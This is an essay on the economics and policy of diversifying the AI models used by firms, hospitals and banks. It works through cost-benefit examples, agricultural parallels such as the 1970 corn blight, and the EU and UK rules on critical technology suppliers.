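Suppose a firm's use of AI is worth $100 million a year. It could send 20 per cent of the work to a second model that costs the same but delivers 5 per cent less value. The worse results would cost the firm $1 million a year, and upkeep would cost another $0.5 million. In return, the firm would avoid $1 million in expected losses and spare other people $4 million in expected losses.

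In the earlier inequality, *b* is 1, *c* is 1.5 and *e* is 4. The firm declines because it would lose $0.5 million, although society as a whole would gain $3.5 million. The outcome depends on the performance gap.

| Performance gap | Total cost | Firm's net gain | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.5m | $0.5m | $4.5m |
| 2.5% | $1.0m | $0 | $4.0m |
| 5% | $1.5m | −$0.5m | $3.5m |
| 10% | $2.5m | −$1.5m | $2.5m |
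| 22.5% | $5.0m | −$4.0m | $0 |
| 30% | $6.5m | −$5.5m | −$1.5m |

The firm uses the second model without any help if the gap is below 2.5 per cent. It declines if the gap is above 22.5 per cent, and is right to do so from everyone's point of view. The market supplies too little diversity only between those two limits. The gap must be measured as a share of the value the firm gets. GPT-6.1 Sol scores about 5 per cent below Opus 5.5, but that doesn't mean its work is worth 5 per cent less.

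A cheaper second model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the $100 million comes from a million tasks, the models cost as much per task as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did in October, and Sol's work is worth 5 per cent less. Each task done by Sol would be worth $5 less but cost $8.77 less, so the firm should use Sol as its main model and Opus as its alternative. Sending a fifth of the work to Opus would then cost a net $750,000 or so, and the $500,000 for upkeep would bring the total to about $1.25 million. The firm would still decline, because it would reduce its own losses by only $1 million.

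The upper limit of 22.5 per cent also assumes that the firm's only alternative is no fallback. Suppose that for the same $0.5 million it could keep an unused standby that works half the time and so prevents half the losses. Society would gain $2 million from the standby, so regular use would be better only if the gap were below 12.5 per cent.

The cost of a fallback depends heavily on how much regular work it needs to stay reliable. If 5 per cent of the firm's work were enough, instead of 20, the original 5 per cent gap would cost $250,000. Upkeep would bring the total to $750,000, which the firm would pay in its own interest.

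All these figures assume a second model already exists. If training one cost $300 million a year, at least 86 firms like this one would have to use it before society's gains covered that cost. The real number would probably be higher, because the first firms to leave a shared system usually reduce other people's risk more than later ones do.

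## Who should pay, and by what means

In the first example, moving to the second-best model would leave a hospital £80,000 a year worse off but would be worth £150,000 to its nine neighbours. The hospital would move if somebody gave it the £80,000. That money could come from the hospitals that stay on the popular model, from everyone the move protects, or from taxpayers.

### Three ways to divide the bill

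The case for charging users who stay is that each of them makes a joint failure worse. In the example with 100 users on one system and a squared loss, each user adds 3.96 units of expected harm to the other 99. A charge of that size would make users take the harm into account, but it would collect 396 units when the expected loss is only 200, because with a squared loss one more failure adds about twice the average harm. A regulator could return the money to all users in equal shares, whichever system they chose, and still influence their choice, because users respond to the difference in charges between systems. Hospitals might still object to paying extra for choosing the best model for their patients, and the tenth hospital to choose it did the same thing as the first nine.

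Charging those who gain may seem fairer, but it invites free-riding. If the nine neighbours split the £80,000, each pays about £8,900 for protection worth about £16,700. Four of them could refuse, and the other five would still gain slightly by paying £16,000 each. Every neighbour would therefore prefer to be one of the four, so the plan probably needs a regional authority with the power to collect the money.

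If taxes fund the second model, no one has to work out who benefits. But people in distant regions pay for protection they don't receive, and the officials who spend the money and the hospitals that receive it lose little if the model turns out to be useless.

| | Those who add to concentration pay | Those who gain protection pay | Taxpayers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | A tiny charge, or none if its failures harm nobody else | Very little | Its ordinary taxes |
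| Hospital | A charge for using the region's usual model | A share of what the region pays the hospital that differs | Nothing directly |
| Bank | A charge in proportion to its critical use | An industry levy, as with deposit insurance | Nothing beyond its taxes, though it could afford more |
| Leading developer | A charge that rises with its share of critical work | Little, since a rival's independence rarely protects it | Its taxes, though it may receive money as a second supplier |
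| Foreign state | Nothing, though its firms may pay where they operate | A contribution, if it agrees to one | Nothing |

Where the state funds a hospital, a charge on the hospital mostly returns public money to the state. It can still change which model the hospital chooses, provided that the hospital's budget doesn't rise to cover it. Banks are better candidates for a charge because they keep the savings from a cheap shared model, while borrowers and depositors bear part of the harm. Banks may also expect the state to rescue them.

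Whether the leading developer should pay is less clear. Its share may have grown simply because its model was better, and a charge based only on size would penalize the developer for accuracy as well as for crowding. If it has made it hard for customers to leave, such as by offering discounts for exclusive use, a regulator could address those terms directly.

Nobody can stop a foreign state from benefiting when a worldwide failure becomes less likely. But when one state is using a spare machine, others can't, so the states that paid for the machines could give one another priority in an emergency.

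An industry levy seems the best way to fund diversity among the AI systems that banks use. Tax funding suits hospitals and the basic work of measuring how models fail, since almost everyone could use the results.

### Corn, seed banks and rare breeds

Agriculture has faced a similar bill for decades. American seed companies make hybrid corn by crossing two lines, and they used to pay workers to remove the pollen-bearing tassels from one line so that it couldn't fertilise itself. Plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm produce no usable pollen, so the companies no longer needed to remove the tassels. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and corn inherits it from the parent that bears the seed. Almost all hybrid corn in the United States had this cytoplasm by 1970, according to *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus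 Pathogens*. Jerald Pataky, of the University of Illinois, traces the uniformity to a series of changes that each solved a specific production problem.

This cytoplasm was highly vulnerable to a new strain of the southern corn leaf blight fungus, which spread from Florida to Minnesota in 1970. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) estimates that the blight destroyed 15 per cent of the crop, at a cost of $1.0 billion. Farmers lost corn, and buyers paid more for what remained.

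Counting corn varieties would have given no warning. That spring, the Illinois scientist Art Hooker pointed out that American hybrids came from many inbred lines but had essentially one cytoplasm, according to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*.

Yet the epidemic lasted only one year, which *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) calls remarkable. AgWeb reports that the solution was to go back to pulling tassels by hand. So the industry had a fallback without a subsidy for diversity. It also knew which trait to remove, and people could still do the old job. A region would have neither advantage if its clerks had left and its model made mistakes for unknown reasons.

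Gene banks instead pay to keep varieties that few farmers currently have a reason to grow. *Importance of Genetic Diversity Assessment in Crop Plants and Its Recent Advances* (Govindaraj, Vetriventhan and Srinivasan, 2015) links the gene banks of CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, to the spread of high-yield varieties that threatened to displace local ones. The network's collections hold more than 760,000 samples of crops, forages and trees, and over ten years they sent more than 1.1 million samples to recipients in 163 countries (Halewood, Jamora and colleagues, 2020, *Germplasm Acquisition and Distribution by CGIAR Genebanks*).

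A few donors paid for much of the recent work to rescue threatened crop samples. The Gates Foundation and Australia's Grains Research and Development Corporation funded a project that regrew about 73,000 of them with partners in 54 countries. Norway's government paid for collecting wild relatives of crops. Stored seeds gradually lose their ability to sprout, so they have to be tested and regrown repeatedly. When money for collecting dried up after the mid-1990s, gene banks took in far fewer new samples, although legal disputes over who owned the plants also contributed.

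The payments that most resemble a subsidy for an unusual AI model go to farmers who keep rare breeds. *Payments for Conservation of Animal Genetic Resources in Agriculture* (Juvančič, Slabe-Erker and colleagues, 2021) examines Slovenia's scheme, which has paid these farmers a fixed amount per unit of livestock since 2002. The money comes from public farm budgets, and trade rules limit it to the farmer's lost income or extra costs. The payment therefore covers *c* in the earlier inequality but not *e*.

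Juvančič and colleagues conclude that the flat payment has not reversed the overall erosion of local breeds, although the three breeds they studied grew in number. The number of Krškopolje pigs rose from about 300 in 2000 to 2,396 in 2018, while the share receiving payments fell from 90 per cent in 2006 to 46 per cent. Demand for their meat probably helped more than the subsidy. In a survey of 301 farmers, those with sheep and goats would have accepted 27 per cent less than the actual payment, while pig farmers wanted 5 per cent more. At the lower price, the same money could have covered about 37 per cent more sheep and goats, assuming that farmers would have accepted the amounts they stated and had enough animals.

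The researchers therefore favour a tender, in which farmers state the payment they need and the government accepts the cheapest suitable offers. A health authority could do the same. Suppose it needs three hospitals to use a different model, and the lowest payments that ten hospitals would accept are £20,000, £40,000 and so on up to £200,000. If it pays each of the three cheapest the lowest rejected offer, £80,000, the total is £240,000 and no hospital acting alone can gain by exaggerating its cost. Paying the same three hospitals the average of all ten amounts, £110,000 each, would cost £330,000.

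The comparison with AI fails in several places. A goat that thrives on Alpine pasture will still thrive there in twenty years, but a language model stored for two years may be too far behind to use. Farmers get another season after a bad harvest, but hospitals can't wait that long to recover from an AI failure. Breeders can often test a plant directly for resistance to a known disease, but nobody has an equally direct test for unknown mistakes that two models share.

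Ownership differs too. Geffersa, Burdon and colleagues (2023), in *The socio-economic challenges of managing pathogen evolution in agriculture*, describe disease resistance as partly a public good because nobody clearly owns the genes, which weakens the incentive to look after them. AI models usually have a clear owner, who can refuse to share them. An additional AI model could also help someone build a weapon, a risk that an additional breed of goat doesn't carry.

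### What the law requires in late 2026

Finance has the most developed rules on shared technology suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and covers banks, insurers, investment firms and others. Its definition of a supplier includes any outside company that provides them with information and communications technology. But only suppliers that regulators designate as critical come under direct European oversight, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains.

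Regulators named the first 19 suppliers in November 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the criteria include how much damage a large-scale failure of the supplier would do, how important the institutions that rely on it are, and how concentrated that reliance is. A notice from Spain's securities regulator (CNMV, 2025) also lists how easily customers could replace the supplier. The regulators drew on registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts.

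The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but no company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that the official who directs the joint oversight expects such companies to meet the criteria in future, though he gave no timetable.

Until then, DORA affects model developers mainly through their customers. In July 2026 the European supervisors issued a statement on how financial firms should manage risks from frontier AI. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the statement created no new duties for developers. But DORA already requires a bank to include terms on disaster recovery, moving data elsewhere, audits and termination in its contracts. Article 29 also requires firms to consider whether a supplier would be hard to replace before they sign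 a contract for an important function. None of these rules requires firms to choose a second supplier.

Direct oversight may have limits even for designated companies. In January, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control European regulators would have over American cloud providers. According to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*, outside suppliers caused about 29 per cent of the 3,383 major technology incidents that EU financial firms reported for 2025, though two-thirds of all the incidents led to little or no disruption.

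Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies in July 2026, and in November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Designated companies must identify and manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). Regulators can make and enforce rules for these companies. The regulators' powers cover only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and banks remain responsible for their own suppliers.

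None of the nine designated providers is a specialist AI developer. A parliamentary committee recommended in January that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers, and it has since said that specific AI firms may need designation as their use grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. AI from outside suppliers is already in 53 per cent of the systems that UK financial firms consider highly important, according to a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey reported in Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. That figure doesn't show how many suppliers the firms share.

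The designated cloud companies also sell access to AI models, so oversight could cover some model services if regulators consider them critical. But both regimes focus on how much harm a supplier's failure would cause and how well the supplier could recover, so a bank could comply fully with either and still use two reliable models that reject the same creditworthy borrowers.

### Matching the instrument to the shortage

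Governments could go further in at least six ways, and each suits a different problem.

| Instrument | Shortage it could fix | Who pays at first | What somebody has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on concentrated use | Too few critical users on other systems | Users | Each system's share of critical work |
| Second-source rule | Too few working fallbacks | Users | Whether the switch works and capacity exists |
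| Public procurement | Too few early customers for a different model | Taxpayers | Quality and joint failures on the agency's own work |
| Subsidy or prize | Too few independent designs | Taxpayers or an industry levy | How many of the main model's failures the new one avoids |
| Public capacity | Too few spare machines | Taxpayers or subscribers | Peak demand and readiness |
| Liability without rescue | Too little concern for losses that fall on others | Users' owners and insurers | The harm and its cause |

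The charge on a system has to change as its number of users changes. In the example with 100 users, suppose the government fixed the charge at 3.96 units for the popular system and charged nothing for the alternative, which fails 3 per cent of the time. All 100 would switch, and the expected loss would rise from 200 to 300. At the best split, with 60 users on one system and 40 on the other, the correct charge is about 2.4 units on both. Suppliers could also avoid the charge by selling the same underlying model under several names, so the measurement has to include shared models, data centres and gateways. Where any single failure would be a disaster, a charge that spreads users over more systems could do harm even if it worked as planned.

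Second-source rules are familiar from computer hardware. When IBM built its personal computer, it wanted a second maker for Intel's processor, and AMD agreed to produce it. AMD's chips protected IBM against a shortage at Intel, but they used Intel's design, so they offered little protection against a flaw in it. A second-source rule for AI could likewise give users a backup system that makes the same mistakes as the first.

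Firms could comply on paper by signing a standby contract that they never test. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* proposes quarterly AI "fire drills", and a supervisor could make some of them unannounced. The cost would be hardest on small users. A tested standby costing £50,000 a year would use up 0.5% of the value of AI to a hospital that gets £10 million from it, but 25% of the value to a clinic that gets £200,000.

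A public buyer can create variety by splitting its contracts among different AI systems rather than signing one national contract, which can destroy variety. The cheapest option for a government may be to stop requiring every hospital to use the same system. If it does assign three hospitals a different model, their patients bear any loss in quality while the whole region benefits, so part of the money should pay for extra checking at those hospitals. Bidders could offer a low price to win a contract, then raise the price once the hospitals depend on them.

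### A ceiling of 0.5

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* also suggests a ceiling of 0.5 on the correlation between AI systems at systemically important financial institutions, which is much stricter than current law. It adds capital surcharges, which would make banks with highly correlated models fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money. The ceiling comes from one model of a financial market, and the paper calls it tentative and subject to further evidence.

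Even the meaning of 0.5 needs care. In the model, each AI trader sees an asset's true value plus an error of

ρ × shared noise + √(1 − ρ²) × private noise.

If the two kinds of noise are equally strong, the errors of two traders have an ordinary correlation of ρ². A ceiling of 0.5 on ρ therefore allows an ordinary correlation of at most 0.25. The paper estimates that ρ is currently 0.60, because returns were 36 per cent less spread out among institutions using AI than among other institutions, and 0.36 is 0.60 squared. A regulator who mistook the ceiling for a limit on ordinary correlation would permit a ρ of up to 0.71, and the average institution would already comply.

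The paper's simulations give the ceiling modest support. Limiting ρ to 0.5 helped a little, but limiting the weight traders gave to AI, relative to human judgment, reduced volatility by 26 per cent. Slowing down AI traders made matters worse. A separate calculation is more favourable to diversity. Reducing ρ from 0.7 to 0.3, with some change in how many institutions use AI, lowered the amplification of extreme losses from 52 per cent to 8 per cent.

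To monitor the danger, the paper proposes an index that multiplies the share of institutions using AI by ρ and by the strength of the feedback from prices to fundamental values. The paper's estimates of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.28 give an index of about 0.12. The index wouldn't suit hospitals, because sorting a referral doesn't change how urgent it is. The feedback is therefore zero, and the index would be zero even if every hospital in the country used one model.

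The ceiling is also hard to enforce because correlation is measured between two banks. If a pair exceeds the ceiling, the regulator has to decide which bank must change, and an auditor needs records from both.

A supplier could also meet a ceiling on error correlation by making its model worse. Suppose the main model errs on 2 per cent of cases, and a supplier sells a copy that repeats all those errors and adds random ones on about 5.7 per cent of the remaining cases. The copy errs on about 7.5 per cent of cases, and the ordinary correlation between the two models' errors is 0.5. The copy meets a limit of 0.5 but is still wrong whenever the main model is, much as different corn hybrids with the same cytoplasm shared its weakness.

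Prizes can avoid this trick by paying for the share of the main model's failures that a new model handles correctly, with a minimum standard of overall accuracy, so the degraded copy would earn nothing. A prize would also help with the problem Acemoglu described, because an inventor could collect it as soon as the design worked, before anyone overtook it. The organisers would need a steady supply of secret test cases, because a developer that obtained them could train a model to pass. They would also have to keep updating which main model they use, because the leading model changes every seven weeks or so, and a new model that corrects the current leader may add little to the next one.

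### Capacity and liability

None of this supplies the machines needed when ten hospitals switch at once. A government could reserve some, run an open-weight model on them and charge hospitals a subscription. If it offered the reserve free, hospitals might drop their own fallbacks and leave the region with one shared standby. Subscribers could also understate their needs to reduce their fees. A fair penalty would be to serve them only up to the amount they paid for.

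Private suppliers may resist public competition, as they did with hybrid seed. *Breeding confusion* recounts how American seed companies successfully argued that new corn varieties from publicly funded programmes were unfair competition. AI companies could say the same about a public model, particularly if it were good enough for ordinary use.

Making users liable for harm requires no judgment about which models are independent, but it can leave part of the externality in place. If all 100 users fail and courts divide the harm of 10,000 units equally, each owes 100, although the total would have been 199 lower without any one of them. Firms could also put their AI work into a subsidiary with few assets, so the rule would have to require insurance or minimum capital. And when the cause of harm is uncertain, the threat of damages might lead hospitals to give up a model that does more good than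 harm.

A government's promise not to rescue failing institutions would be more believable if it protected the service but not its owners. For example, it could keep a failed bank's payments running while shareholders lost their investment. A public hospital has no shareholders, so damages would come out of its care budget. In that case, it makes more sense to subsidize a fallback outright.

### Weak models and more developers

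Officials may also spend the money badly, by favouring a domestic company, continuing to fund a model because they chose it, or accepting a label such as "sovereign" as proof of independence. A weak enough model would leave society worse off even if it cost nothing to build. Paying only for measured results, with a fixed end date, would limit the damage but make the programme less useful to a developer that needs money before it has results.

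Having more frontier developers could do much greater harm. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first transformative AI, each able to move faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, extra teams could increase the danger, especially when taking risks mattered more than skill. Each new developer also adds model weights that could be stolen and safeguards that may fail.

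This objection is strong against subsidising a new frontier laboratory but weak against most of the other instruments. Charges, second-source rules and reserved capacity can work with models that already exist, although more demand for alternatives could still attract new developers. Prizes could go to models for particular tasks. A fallback that sorts referrals doesn't need to find security flaws or design proteins, so a government could pay for several without adding much to the race. Such fallbacks would do little to help a hospital that had come to use one general model for everything else as well.
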